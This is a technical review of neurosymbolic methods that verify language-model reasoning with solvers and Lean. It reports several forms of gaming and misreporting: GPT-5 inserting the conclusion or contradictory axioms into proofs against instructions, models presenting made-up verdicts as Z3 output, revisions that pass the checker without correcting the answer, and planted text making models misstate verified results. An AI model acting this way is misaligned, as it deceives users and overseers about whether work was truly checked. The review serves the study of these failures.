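| A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies | a child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies | document |
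| Charlie qualifies in 2023 | none | – |

At the second step, the record contains Charlie's birth year but nothing about ages. The added premise is

$$\forall x,y:\ \text{age}(x,y)\le y-\text{birthYear}(x)$$

which gives 2023 − 2005 = 18. The third step passes because the document's rule is stronger than the step requires. The fourth follows from what the record already contains.

If the document had no such rule, the third step would be ungrounded. If the last step denied that Charlie qualifies, it would be a contradiction. Feng and colleagues write that "at most 15" would also be a contradiction, but the premise in their example only sets an upper limit of 18, which an age of 15 or less satisfies, so the step would be ungrounded. Refuting it would also require a lower limit in the record, such as the rule that a person's age is at least the current year minus the birth year minus one.

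### Three chains that failed

Feng and colleagues give a real example of each error. In a ProofWriter problem, one step in the chain of thought was that the mouse eats the tiger and nothing else eats anything. VeriCoT found no support for the second claim and marked the step as ungrounded. That second claim is actually false, because the rabbit eats the dog in the problem, but this fact was not among the premises in the record. The final answer didn't depend on the claim and was right.

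The contradiction comes from BioASQ, a set of questions about medical research. The question was whether connexin hemichannels, which are pores in cell membranes, can deliver drugs. One step in the chain was that the pores let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, and a later step was that they let through large therapeutic molecules. The model added the "common-sense" premise that all such molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons, and Z3 then found a conflict, so the verdict is only as reliable as that premise.

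The untranslatable step comes from SARA, a set of tax-law questions. A chain about an employer's payments for farm work included the remark that "there might be jurisdictional implications", and the model could not express a possibility in the solver's language. The remark was a caution rather than a reasoning mistake, but the model deleted it after receiving the error, and the chain then passed.

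### What a pass says about the answer

Most chains failed, most commonly because of ungrounded steps. The table gives percentages for 400 ProofWriter questions, 340 BioASQ questions and 367 SARA questions. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Dataset | Chains that pass | Right answers among passed chains | Right answers among failed chains | Right answers that go unverified |
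|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2 | 94.1 | 60.8 | 43.9 |
| BioASQ | 25.3 | 84.3 | 80.5 | 73.8 |
| SARA | 15.2 | 87.0 | 78.8 | 83.5 |

On ProofWriter, for example, 75.8% of all answers were right, and 42.5% were both right and verified. The accuracy of the failed chains is therefore

$$\frac{75.8-42.5}{100-45.2}\approx 60.8\%$$

A pass on ProofWriter is strong evidence that the answer is right. On BioASQ it is very weak evidence, because answers from failed chains were right almost as often. The gap on SARA is larger, but only about 56 chains passed, so it is within the margin of error, as is the gap on BioASQ. The results support Feng and colleagues' claim that a pass strongly predicts a correct answer, but only for the synthetic problems.

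VeriCoT still verified far more chains than the alternatives. Explanation-Refiner, an earlier system that uses a theorem prover to repair explanations, verified 14.8% of the chains from ProofWriter, 1.5% from BioASQ and 6.8% from SARA. Without the search for premises, VeriCoT verified only 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6%. Most steps therefore depend on premises the chain hasn't established.

The search also adds a source of error, because a language model proposes the premises. In another evaluation, a language model acting as a judge found that the source text supported 87% to 96% of the premises attributed to it. The judge accepted 93% of the common-sense premises for BioASQ but only 84% of those for tax law.

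### Rewriting and training with the verdicts

When a chain failed, Feng and colleagues showed the model the formulas, premises and errors and asked for a revision. These are the percentages before and after:

| Dataset | Chains that pass | Right answers among passed chains | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2 → 60.1 | 94.1 → 90.1 | 75.8 → 74.1 |
| BioASQ | 25.3 → 33.4 | 84.3 → 86.3 | 81.4 → 82.0 |
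| SARA | 15.2 → 25.2 | 87.0 → 85.5 | 80.0 → 81.4 |

Many more chains passed, but the number of right answers hardly changed. On ProofWriter, about 78% of the chains that passed only after a revision had the right answer, compared with 94% of those that passed the first time. Some revisions evidently passed the check without correcting the answer.

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on Claude's chains. On ProofWriter, training on verified chains raised its accuracy from 47.5% to 51.1%, while training on randomly chosen chains left it at 47.3%. On BioASQ, accuracy rose from 77.4% to 79.7% with verified chains and to 78.5% with random ones. The difference between verified and random chains is about 15 questions on ProofWriter and 4 on BioASQ. A further round of training taught the model to prefer chains that pass verification to chains that fail. This raised the pass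 rate by about four points on each dataset but changed accuracy by less than one point.

### Comparing flagged steps with human labels

Final answers test a step checker only indirectly, because a good checker should reject some chains that end in the right answer. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) tested the verdicts of their system, ReasonDiag, on individual steps. ReasonDiag looks up factual claims on the web and uses Z3 to test whether each sentence follows from earlier ones. Annotators labeled 1,171 checkable sentences from 13 long chains of thought.

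| Method | Faulty sentences that it flagged | Flagged sentences that were faulty |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 80% | 31% |
| GPT-5, asked for a yes-or-no verdict | 66% | 43% |

ReasonDiag found more of the errors, but more than two thirds of its flags were false alarms. It counts even a small unstated assumption as a logical error, whereas VeriCoT would first look for a premise to fill the gap. Chen and colleagues accept the false alarms because the people using ReasonDiag can inspect the evidence behind each flag. If an automatic filter had this error rate, most of the steps it discarded would be sound.

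### Three systems that intervene earlier

VeriCoT and ReasonDiag check a chain after the model has finished it. Three systems from 2026 act before the model gives a final answer: *SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues), *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues) and *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues).

| System | What it checks | What it does on failure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SymStep | whether a claim is consistent with earlier claims | reports the conflict and asks for another claim | about 7 model calls per puzzle |
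| LogicTrack | whether a step follows from the premises it lists | returns to that step and has the model rewrite it | translating and judging every step |
| CPUNeSy | whether the source supports the facts given to the solver | withholds the answer | about twice the tokens |

### SymStep: one claim at a time

SymStep solves Zebra puzzles and similar logic puzzles. On each turn, the model makes one claim in a fixed format, such as "Alice, pet, Cat". A simple program can read this format, so no language model has to translate the claim. The checker keeps a list of the values still possible for each person and attribute. If it accepts that Alice has the cat, it removes the cat from everyone else's list. When only one value remains on a list, the checker fills it in. It rejects any claim that would leave a list empty. A version with hints also tells the model which unsettled list is shortest.

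The check tests only whether a new claim is consistent with the record, not whether it follows from it. An invented claim that fits the record can therefore pass and then cause the check to reject correct claims that contradict it. A mistranslated sentence could cause the same problem in the 2021 story writer.

With Claude Haiku, SymStep solved 28 of 35 small puzzles from ZebraLogicBench without hints and 34 with them. Chain of thought solved none, which is hard to believe. A random guess would be right one time in eight on the smallest puzzles, which have two houses and three features, and GPT-4o solved most of the easy Zebra puzzles by chain of thought in He and Wang's experiments. Usmanova and colleagues found that another model, Claude Sonnet, had scores of 0% because a program couldn't read its wordier answers. The same fault may have affected Haiku's chain-of-thought results. SymStep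 also solved all 15 problems from law-school admission tests, but so did Haiku when it answered directly.

The most informative experiment tested the hints and the rejections separately, using six puzzles and three runs. Haiku solved every puzzle with hints alone and 72% with rejections alone. It seldom contradicted itself, but it often got stuck without hints. The checker therefore helped mainly by keeping track of the possibilities and choosing what to work on next. It also filled in about 60% of the values itself.

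### LogicTrack: back to the first failed step

LogicTrack handles ordinary English. The model has to write each step in three parts: the premises it uses, any background assumptions, and a conclusion. GPT-4o-mini translates the step and judges whether its premises and assumptions are acceptable, and Z3 tests whether they entail the conclusion. The step's score combines the two results:

$$\text{score}=\lambda\,R_{\text{fidelity}}+(1-\lambda)\,R_{\text{solver}}$$

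The first term is 1 if the premises and assumptions pass every check and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 for a proven conclusion, 0 for one that Z3 refutes or cannot read, and a value between 0 and 1 for an undecided one. If the score is below 0.8, or the average over the chain falls below 0.5, the model receives a description of the failure and rewrites the step. After two failed retries, the system accepts the best-scoring attempt, so a finished chain can still contain invalid steps.

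Hu and colleagues compared LogicTrack with ordinary chain of thought using seven models and eight datasets, including FOLIO, ProofWriter and SARA. The table gives average percentages.

| Model | Right answers | Right answers with every step verified |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81.0 → 81.1 | 19.4 → 27.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7 → 78.5 | 21.5 → 46.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | 68.5 → 70.4 | 26.1 → 39.7 |
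| Llama 3.1, 8B | 55.1 → 56.8 | 9.2 → 32.8 |
| Mistral, 7B | 49.6 → 52.8 | 18.4 → 29.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 66.3 → 70.6 | 16.3 → 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 74.0 → 75.1 | 23.8 → 41.4 |

The gains in the last column are much larger, but the checker that produced those scores was also used to decide which steps to rewrite, as in the 2021 story experiments. Answer accuracy, which is measured independently of the checker, rose by less than five points for every model except GPT-4o-mini.

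The solver may also not be the main reason for the additional right answers. On SARA, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 60.3% to 71.0% when only the judgment of the premises could trigger a rewrite, and to 73.2% with the solver. Llama did slightly better with the judgment alone (64.0%) than with the full system (63.6%). The solver had a much larger effect on the share of steps that passed verification.

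Hu and colleagues then trained three of the open models on about 6,000 chains, many of which contain a step that failed the checker, a marker for going back, and the corrected step. Llama's accuracy rose to 68.1% without an outside checker. But the share of its steps that failed verification barely changed, from 42% before training to 43% after, perhaps partly because the new chains include steps that the model abandons.

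### CPUNeSy: facts that need a certificate

CPUNeSy guards against false premises by controlling which facts the model may give to the solver. In one of its legal questions, two people sign a subscription form in which they promise to conclude a formal contract within thirty days. One later refuses, and the question is whether the other can claim damages. The model reads four facts from the story, including the promise and the refusal. Fixed rules from Chinese contract law then imply that the form is a preliminary contract, that the refusal breaches it, and that the other person can claim damages.

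The model may not enter "this is a preliminary contract" as a fact, because that conclusion must come from the rules. In the main experiment, the prompt imposed this restriction. In a later test, a program enforced it and rejected all 120 conclusions that the researchers had planted as facts. The model also reads each story twice, and the system answers only if both readings give the same result.

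The 240 legal questions take two to four inferences each, and half of them are missing a link in the chain. The table gives the results for a model called K3. Refusals count as errors.

| Method | Right answers | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 84.6% | 611 |
| Chain of thought with the rules in the prompt | 87.9% | 759 |
| One reading, then the solver | 98.8% | 606 |
| Two agreeing readings, then the solver | 97.1% | 1,212 |

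The solver accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Requiring two readings to agree, instead of relying on one, removed the last two wrong answers but caused six more refusals. It also doubles the number of tokens, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be.

In a test of medical calculations, the language model extracted a patient's values and a verified calculator computed the answer. With DeepSeek as the model, CPUNeSy answered 67% of the questions and got 95.2% of those right. If refusals count as errors, its score was 63.5%, well below the 85.5% that DeepSeek achieved with the formulas in its prompt. Letting DeepSeek give uncertified answers to the questions CPUNeSy refused raised the total to 90.4%.

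Requiring two readings to agree doesn't help when the model misreads a text the same way both times. Two other models, DeepSeek-chat and Qwen2.5-72B, often did this on the legal questions. With two readings and the solver, they scored about eight points lower than with the better of the two chain-of-thought methods.

For ContractNLI, a dataset about what contracts do and don't say, Li and colleagues added another check, in which a language model compares each fact with the contract. With DeepSeek, the check withheld 63 of the 252 wrong answers on which both readings had agreed, along with 51 of 1,533 right ones. With another model, Seed 2.0 Lite, it withheld 8 of 128 wrong answers and 14 right ones. Between 12% and 13% of the answers that received a certificate were still wrong.

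## When the translation into logic is wrong

A solver that receives the wrong formula returns a correct answer to the wrong question. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, divide the path from a question to a checked answer into three stages:

1. Formalization: a language model translates the question into a formula.
2. Decision: a solver decides the formula and returns a verdict.
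3. Narration: a language model turns the verdict into the sentence that the user reads.

Only the second stage comes with a guarantee. A solver can supply a certificate with its verdict (a satisfying assignment or a proof) that a separate program verifies. The certificate shows that the verdict is correct for the formula, but not that the formula matches the user's question or that the final sentence matches the verdict. If 90% of the formalizations are faithful and 99% of the reports are accurate, about 89% of the answers are free of errors in both steps, even if the solver makes no mistakes.

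The third stage is the easier one to repair. The formula (x ∨ y) ∧ ¬x ∧ ¬y is unsatisfiable because it requires x and y to both be false and at least one of them to be true. A model that has the verdict "unsat" in its prompt can still write that the formula is satisfiable. Huang and Deng found that text planted in the material the model reads often made it state the opposite of a verified verdict. Their remedy is to replace the model in this step with an ordinary program that converts "unsat" into a fixed sentence and shows it to the user. This works whenever the verdict alone determines the answer, as with a yes-or-no question, but a model still has to write any longer explanation of the verdict.

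No such program exists for the first stage, because nobody has a formal version of the English sentence to compare the formula with.

### Proofs that compile

Lean's kernel checks every step of a proof, but it accepts whatever axioms the file declares. In a logic puzzle, the model writes all of those axioms itself, so it could make a proof succeed by misstating the premises. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) calls this formalization gaming. Under its definition, an unfaithful formula counts as gaming if it lets a proof compile that a faithful one would not have allowed, whatever the model's intentions.

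GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were tested on 303 problems, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, a benchmark of multi-step logic questions. In the basic version, the model wrote axioms, theorem and proof in one pass and chose its own answer. In two other versions, it had to prove a prescribed answer or report failure, and it did this twice for every problem, once with "true" and once with "false". One of these versions also included a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. Unless the premises contradict each other, a single faithful set of axioms can support at most one of the two answers, so proofs of both are a sign that the model tampered with the axioms.

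Between 87% and 99% of the files compiled. The models rarely cheated, and mostly reported failure when the prescribed answer was wrong. On FOLIO, both proofs succeeded for 7 to 11 problems, depending on the model and version, but several of those problems had faulty data. In one story, James works in the lab according to one premise but not according to the next. Excluding the faulty problems left between 0 and 4.

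Kim and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4.5 to check the 124 compiled proofs that led to a wrong "true" or "false". It classified 95 of the formalizations as faithful. The unfaithful share was 16% without the hint and 35% with it, but these percentages are based on only 12 and 17 unfaithful cases.

Kim and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found six errors that it had missed. In one problem, the conclusion was about "a design by Max", which DeepSeek-R1 translated as a design that Max adores. The model mentioned this reinterpretation in its chain of thought, but the judge passed the formula. A wrong formula that happens to give the right answer is even harder to find, because nothing flags it for inspection. The experiment is therefore good evidence against frequent, blatant cheating, but weaker evidence that the translations were faithful.

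### Axioms added after the translation

Kim and colleagues then separated the two jobs. In the first stage, the model wrote the axioms and the theorem and left the proof blank. In the second, they gave it this file and instructed it to write the proof and change nothing else.

GPT-5 often disobeyed. Over three runs of the 303 problems, it added an axiom in 107 cases. Two of these came from problems with faulty data, and the judge sorted the other 105:

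| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| Common knowledge that the premises don't state | 17 |
| A claim with no basis in the premises or common sense | 13 |
| An axiom that contradicts the others | 12 |
| Another mistranslation | 2 |
| A harmless addition | 2 |

Adding a contradictory axiom works as well as adding the conclusion itself, because anything follows from a contradiction. Adding axioms seems to be a fallback after failure. On problems where GPT-5 added an axiom in some runs but not others, the runs with an addition took 2.06 attempts on average and the others took 1.31. The setup may have encouraged this, since a model that found the axioms too weak could not send them back for correction.

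DeepSeek-R1 added an axiom only once. Its errors were in the translation itself. In one example from FOLIO, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics.

| | GPT-5 (faithful) | DeepSeek-R1 (unfaithful) |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | `WonMostMedalsInLocation US Tokyo` | `wonMostMedals US lastOlympic` |
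| Conclusion | `WonMostMedalsInEvent US LastOlympics` | `wonMostMedals US lastOlympic` |
| Final answer | uncertain | true |

The only real inference in the problem was from a place to an event, which requires a rule that whoever won the most medals at the place where an event was held won the most medals at that event. GPT-5 kept the place and the event separate without a rule to link them, and added the conclusion as an axiom. It still answered "uncertain", with an acknowledgement that the axiom was illegitimate. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the premise as if it were already the conclusion, although its chain of thought had earlier included the statement that this reading "would make the theorem trivial".

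The correct answer is "true", so a test that looks only at answers would reward the wrong formula and penalize the right one.

Added axioms are also easier for a program to catch than mistranslations. Comparing the files from the two stages reveals every added axiom, and a stricter system could keep them out by pasting the new proof into the old file. If the first stage mistranslates the problem, the two files still agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. Kim and colleagues give no total for DeepSeek-R1's mistranslations. Separating the stages did not improve accuracy either. It was 59% to 76% with separate stages and 70% to 87% when one pass did everything.

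### Contracts and unstated assumptions

Even people disagree about how to translate contracts faithfully into logic. Each item in the ContractNLI dataset pairs a contract clause with a statement that the clause may entail, contradict or leave open. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) relabeled 400 of these items by the strict definition that a solver uses. This changed 109 labels, 89 of them to "neutral", meaning that the clause leaves the statement open.

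One clause allows a recipient to use confidential information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". This doesn't strictly imply that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the clause doesn't say that the agreement states why the information was disclosed. Two annotators using the strict definition agreed on 81% of the labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether a statement was entailed or neutral.

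Five language models translated the clauses and statements into logic. The prompt also told them to write any background assumptions as formulas, and some of these assumptions were invented. One formalization of a clause about returning materials on request added permissions, duties and post-contract obligations that had no basis in the text.

Wang and colleagues then obtained two verdicts for each item, one from running the formulas in Z3 and one from the language model that had written them. They told the model to classify the item by running the solver. The table shows how often each verdict matched the strict label.

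| Model | Verdict the model reported | Z3's actual verdict | Unusable programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

The models' own verdicts look more accurate than Z3's, partly because an unusable program counts as an error for Z3. On usable programs, Z3 was about 59% accurate with DeepSeek's formulas, which closes most of the gap.

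More seriously, all five models presented classifications as the solver's result when Z3, given the same formulas, returned something else. Typically the model reported "entailed" or "contradicted" and Z3 found neither. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen when unusable programs are excluded. Wang and colleagues use the term "scope laundering" for presenting informal reasoning as the output of a formal tool. They don't say whether the models had a solver available to run. If the models had none, the honest response would have been to report that. Either way, a reader who sees a formula next to a verdict would wrongly assume that the verdict came from the formula.

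Huang and Deng's remedy applies here too. If an ordinary program calls Z3 and records the verdict, the model cannot make one up. This does not supply the missing assumptions, but Wang and colleagues propose, and have not yet tested, using the solver to find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would turn "neutral" into a definite verdict. A lawyer could then decide whether to accept an assumption such as "the agreement states the purpose of disclosure".

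### Why three translations can be better than one

A common defense against mistranslation is to translate the same sentence several times and accept the result only if the translations agree. How well this works depends on what causes the errors.

Suppose each translation is wrong 10% of the time, and the errors are independent. For three translations,

$$P(\text{all right})=0.9^3=72.9\%\qquad P(\text{all wrong})=0.1^3=0.1\%$$

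In the remaining 27% of cases, some translations are right and others are wrong, so they disagree and the system abstains. Even if three wrong translations always matched, only about 0.14% of the accepted formulas would be wrong, compared with 10% for a single translation.

Now suppose that the errors all come from ambiguous sentences, and that every model misreads them in the same way. "Staff may bring a guest on Fridays and Saturdays if they book" might require booking for both days or only for Saturdays. If the policy's author meant only Saturdays and all three models translate it as both days, the translations agree, and the system accepts a wrong formula with full confidence. A small proportion of such sentences is enough to spoil the result. The middle column below assumes that 2% of sentences have a shared misreading and that independent errors bring each model's total error rate to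 10%.

| | All errors independent | 2% of sentences misread by all | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three right | 72.9% | 75.9% | 90% |
| Translations disagree | 27.0% | 22.0% | 0% |
| All three wrong | 0.1% | 2.1% | 10% |
| Wrong formulas among those accepted | 0.14% | 2.6% | 10% |

Using different models for the translations makes some errors more independent, but it doesn't help with a sentence that most people and models would misread.

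### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a checker built on this idea. It became generally available in August 2025, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). Companies use it to test what their chatbots tell customers about refunds, benefits and similar policies. An, Bayless and colleagues explain how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, which first appeared in November 2025.

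The first part of the system translates a policy document into rules once, in advance. Domain experts can inspect the rules, test them on examples and correct them. The second part translates each chatbot answer into premises and a conclusion, using the variables the policy defines. A solver then tests the conclusion against the rules.

An and colleagues illustrate this with a park that charges $50 for admission, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get a 40% discount but pay a $10 processing fee, and a 10% tax applies to the final expense. Visitors can pay up to half of the admission with credits, which cost $0.60 per dollar of value and are sold in multiples of five. Using any credits caps the discount at 25%. A senior with $35.40 asks about a low-season visit, and the chatbot replies that this is not enough.

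The obvious calculation supports the chatbot's answer. The low-season fee is $37.50, the discount reduces it to $22.50, the processing fee raises it to $32.50, and tax brings the total to $35.75. But with $15 of credits, the fee is $28.125 plus the $10 processing fee, or $38.125. The credits cost $9, the remaining $23.125 is paid in cash, and 10% tax on the combined $32.125 brings the total to $35.34, so the senior can get in with six cents to spare. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged the chatbot's answer correct. The solver found one scenario in which the answer is right and another in which it is wrong, and the system returned both.

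To guard against mistranslation, three language models translate each answer. Comparing the formulas as text would be useless, because "at least 50" and "not less than 50" mean the same, so a solver compares them by meaning. The confidence in a premise P and conclusion C is the share of the k translations T that support the step from one to the other without ruling out the premise:

$$\text{confidence}(P,C)=\frac{\big|\{T:\ T\models(P\Rightarrow C)\ \text{and}\ T\not\models\neg P\}\big|}{k}$$

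By default, all three have to agree. If they don't, the system labels the translation ambiguous and gives no verdict on the answer. Otherwise it returns one of these findings:

| Finding | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | the rules and premises entail the conclusion |
| Invalid | they contradict the conclusion |
| Satisfiable | they leave the conclusion open |
| Impossible | the premises contradict the rules |

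There are also findings for text that is too complex or that the policy's variables can't express.

### What "above 99% soundness" measures

An and colleagues define "soundness" as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, so it is a rate rather than a guarantee. A program that rejected everything would score 100%. In their main test, about a third of the answers were wrong, so even a program that approved everything would score 67%. The soundness score therefore means little without the coverage.

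The test used 563 answers to questions about policy documents and checked each answer three times. That gave 1,131 decisions about correct answers and 558 about wrong ones. No person had corrected the translated policies.

| Method | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Soundness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 28.0% |
| Three translations, two must agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 16.9% |
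| Three translations, all must agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 14.9% |
| Language model as judge, three votes, all must agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 32.4% |
| Language model as judge, one vote after long reasoning | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 55.0% |

At the strictest setting, soundness is 99.4%, but the system approves only about one correct answer in seven. Of its 179 approvals, 10 (5.6%) were wrong. Soundness matters to a company that wants few wrong approvals per thousand conversations, but the 5.6% error rate is more useful to a customer who has received an approved answer.

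Redundancy removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals but also 148 of the 317 right ones, so the share of approvals that were wrong fell only from 7.8% to 5.6%. It would have fallen much further if the translation errors had been independent, so some were evidently shared. One likely reason is that all three translations of the chatbot's answer use the same policy model, which comes from a single translation of the policy. If a rule in that model is wrong, three faithful translations of the answer lead to the same wrong verdict.

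In the two rows for language-model judges, about 7% to 8% of approvals were wrong, which is close to the rate for one translation. After long reasoning, the judge approved more than three times as many correct answers as the strictest setting. The formal system's advantages are that it can be set to make very few wrong approvals in total and that it returns the rules behind each verdict.

In its announcement, AWS promised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". On this benchmark, only the system's soundness was near 99%. Its accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all classifications that were right, was 42.4% at the strictest setting because it withheld approval from so many correct answers.

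Correcting the translated policy by hand helps with both problems. An and colleagues tried this on an airline's refund policy with 62 test answers. Several hours of work raised coverage from 25.0% to 45.5% and reduced wrong approvals from two to none, although about two thirds of the tests were available during the corrections. One fault was typical of translated documents. The policy begins by denying refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and much later lists exceptions, including passengers who were denied boarding. The automatic translation turned both passages into unconditional rules, so a passenger denied boarding was both entitled and not entitled to a refund. A question about such a passenger came back as "impossible", which led the reviewers to the two rules.

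They also found ambiguous sentences that no translation could resolve. For example, the airline says a refund is possible if a flight is at least five hours late, but doesn't make clear whether passengers who flew anyway can claim it.

### What happens to an answer that fails

According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the product works in "detect mode only", returning its findings to the customer's software without blocking anything. That software then shows the answer anyway, has a model rewrite it, or asks the user for more information.

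When the finding is "satisfiable", the two scenarios show which condition the answer left out. In the park example, the chatbot could add "unless you buy credits". With human-corrected policies from six businesses, three rounds of rewriting raised the share of valid answers from 9% to 46%. On the benchmark with uncorrected policies, three rounds raised it only from 10.5% to 19.2%, and ten rounds to 23.6%. In both cases, the checker that supplied the feedback also scored the answers. Within five rounds, rewriting made 83% of the "invalid" answers and 69% of the "satisfiable" ones valid, but only 25% of those with ambiguous translations, where the problem was often in the policy's variables.

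Since June 2026, customers have been able to let the system repair those variables itself. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes one procedure that rewrites the variables' descriptions so that translations agree more often, and another that changes a policy until it passes the customer's tests. Translations that agree more often aren't necessarily more accurate, and a policy can pass the tests without matching the document.

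Even a correct "valid" result covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine, the system may mark this claim as valid.

### Keeping several formulas instead of one

When a sentence is ambiguous, the translations form a range of weaker and stronger claims, and taking a vote throws that information away. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, use the range. Their example is the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated", for which a language model might produce four formulas:

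- A: every request uses mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates, and carries a signed token for payments.
- B: every request uses mutual TLS and comes from an approved network address.
- C: every request uses mutual TLS.
- D: every request carries valid credentials of some kind.

A solver can show that A and B each entail C, and that C entails D. Which formula is right depends on the context and on what the formula is for. A company that enforces the rule needs a formula at least as strict as the rule, or violations will get through. A customer who relies on the rule needs a formula no stricter than the rule, so that it implies nothing the rule doesn't guarantee.

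The system looks for a formula to enforce by starting with a strict one and trying to relax it step by step. Moving from a stricter formula u to a weaker formula v admits the extra cases v ∧ ¬u. For the step from A to C, these are the cases where every request uses mutual TLS but some request lacks the payment token. The system uses a second language model to judge whether the original sentence would still hold in those cases. The sentence would not hold if the service has to comply with a card-industry standard that requires payment-specific authorization, and the search would then stay at A.

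The final choice is safe if the second model never wrongly approves a step. If it wrongly refuses one, the result is stricter than necessary but still safe to enforce. In 20 cloud security cases that experts judged, the method made no unsafe choices, while choosing the most common formula was unsafe in five. The ordering seems to matter. When the same model judged each formula as a whole instead of the steps between formulas, it made unsafe choices in 25% of the cases and rejected every formula in another 30%. A larger test with 152 statements found at least three unsafe choices, so the second model does sometimes wrongly approve a step.

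### Dropping drafts that can't be right

Some wrong formulas reveal themselves when a solver runs them. Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-and-Prune*, rely on the fact that a multiple-choice question has exactly one right answer. Their system repeats the following steps up to 20 times per question:

1. The language model drafts a plan in English that lists the objects, the variables and how to express each clue.
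2. It writes a solver program that follows the plan, with up to two rounds of repair if the program doesn't run.
3. The solver tests every answer option.
4. The system drops the draft unless exactly one option survives.

The system then takes a vote among the surviving drafts. The plans vary from draft to draft, which produces different readings of the puzzle. Each program follows its plan closely, which avoids syntax errors.

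A race with two clues shows what the test catches. Ann finished ahead of Ben, and Cal finished ahead of Ann. Who won?

| Draft | Possible winners | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both clues right | Cal | kept |
| Second clue left out | Ann or Cal | dropped |
| Invented clue that Ben finished ahead of Cal | nobody | dropped |
| Second clue reversed | Ann | kept, though wrong |

On AR-LSAT, a set of law-school admission test puzzles, GPT-4 with 20 drafts answered 45.1% of the questions correctly without step 4 and 78.4% with it. Without step 4, going from 10 drafts to 20 added less than one percentage point, because most of the extra drafts were faulty too. The test is a strong signal even for a single draft, since 84% of the single drafts that left exactly one option gave the right answer, though only 43% of single drafts did leave exactly one.

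Drafts like the one in the last row of the table account for most of the remaining errors. GPT-4 failed on 51 of the 230 questions in the failure analysis. On 19 of them, the system dropped every draft and gave no answer, and on the other 32, the vote among the drafts it kept selected a wrong option.

With GPT-4o, the method used about 125,000 tokens per question for 20 drafts, compared with 2,000 for one chain of thought. However, voting over 20 chains of thought reached only 38%. Stronger models gain less from the method. With 10 drafts, DeepSeek-R1 improved from 83.0% to 93.8%, while Kimi-K2.5 scored 95.4%, compared with 95.7% by chain of thought.

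Pruning made practically no difference on three easier benchmarks, where nearly all the drafts were already right. The test also depends on the form of the question. For a contract clause or a refund policy, "the text doesn't settle this" can be a correct answer, so a formula that leaves the matter open isn't evidence of a mistranslation.

### Tests for empty and false formulas

Programs can also test a formalized theorem, though formal mathematics has no answer options to count. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) translate a standard reference work on mathematical functions into Lean and test the results with two language-model checks, followed by two mechanical tests. In the first check, a model compares the Lean statement directly with the original. In the second, a model translates the Lean statement back into English without seeing the original or any comments, and another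 model compares the two English versions.

The first test checks for empty theorems by replacing the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary statement and running the proof again. If the proof still compiles, it never used the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other. In the second test, which is numerical, a program converts the Lean statement into ordinary calculations where possible and evaluates it at sample points.

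The first test came out of a real mistake. A theorem about the zeros of a Fresnel integral, a function from optics, lists the zeros in order of increasing absolute value. The Lean version listed them in order of increasing real part. No such list can contain all the zeros, because some have real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so the list would have no first entry. The theorem's assumptions were therefore contradictory, so it applied to nothing. Every language-model judge accepted it and the proof compiled, and only the test for emptiness caught the error.

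The numerical test caught a different kind of error, in which the translation was faithful and the original was false. An exercise claimed that for any suitable function f, a single constant C satisfies

$$\left|1-\frac{T_m(z)}{f(0)}\right|\le C\,|z|^{m+1}$$

for all m and all z with |z| ≤ 1, where T_m is the Taylor polynomial of degree m, the first m + 1 terms of f's power series around 0. For f(z) = eᶻ and m = 1, the polynomial is 1 + z and the left side is |z|, so C would have to be at least 1/|z|, which grows without limit as z approaches 0. A judge that only compares the English with the Lean has no reason to object.

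Mei and Douglas compared the full set of checks with GPT-5.5 as a single judge on three collections of labeled statements. Each cell shows the GPT-5.5 result first and the full set's result second.

| Collection | Wrong statements among those accepted | Correct statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical functions | 15.7% → 4.8% | 17.6% → 45.1% |
| Graduate mathematics | 4.4% → 1.9% | 11.4% → 38.4% |
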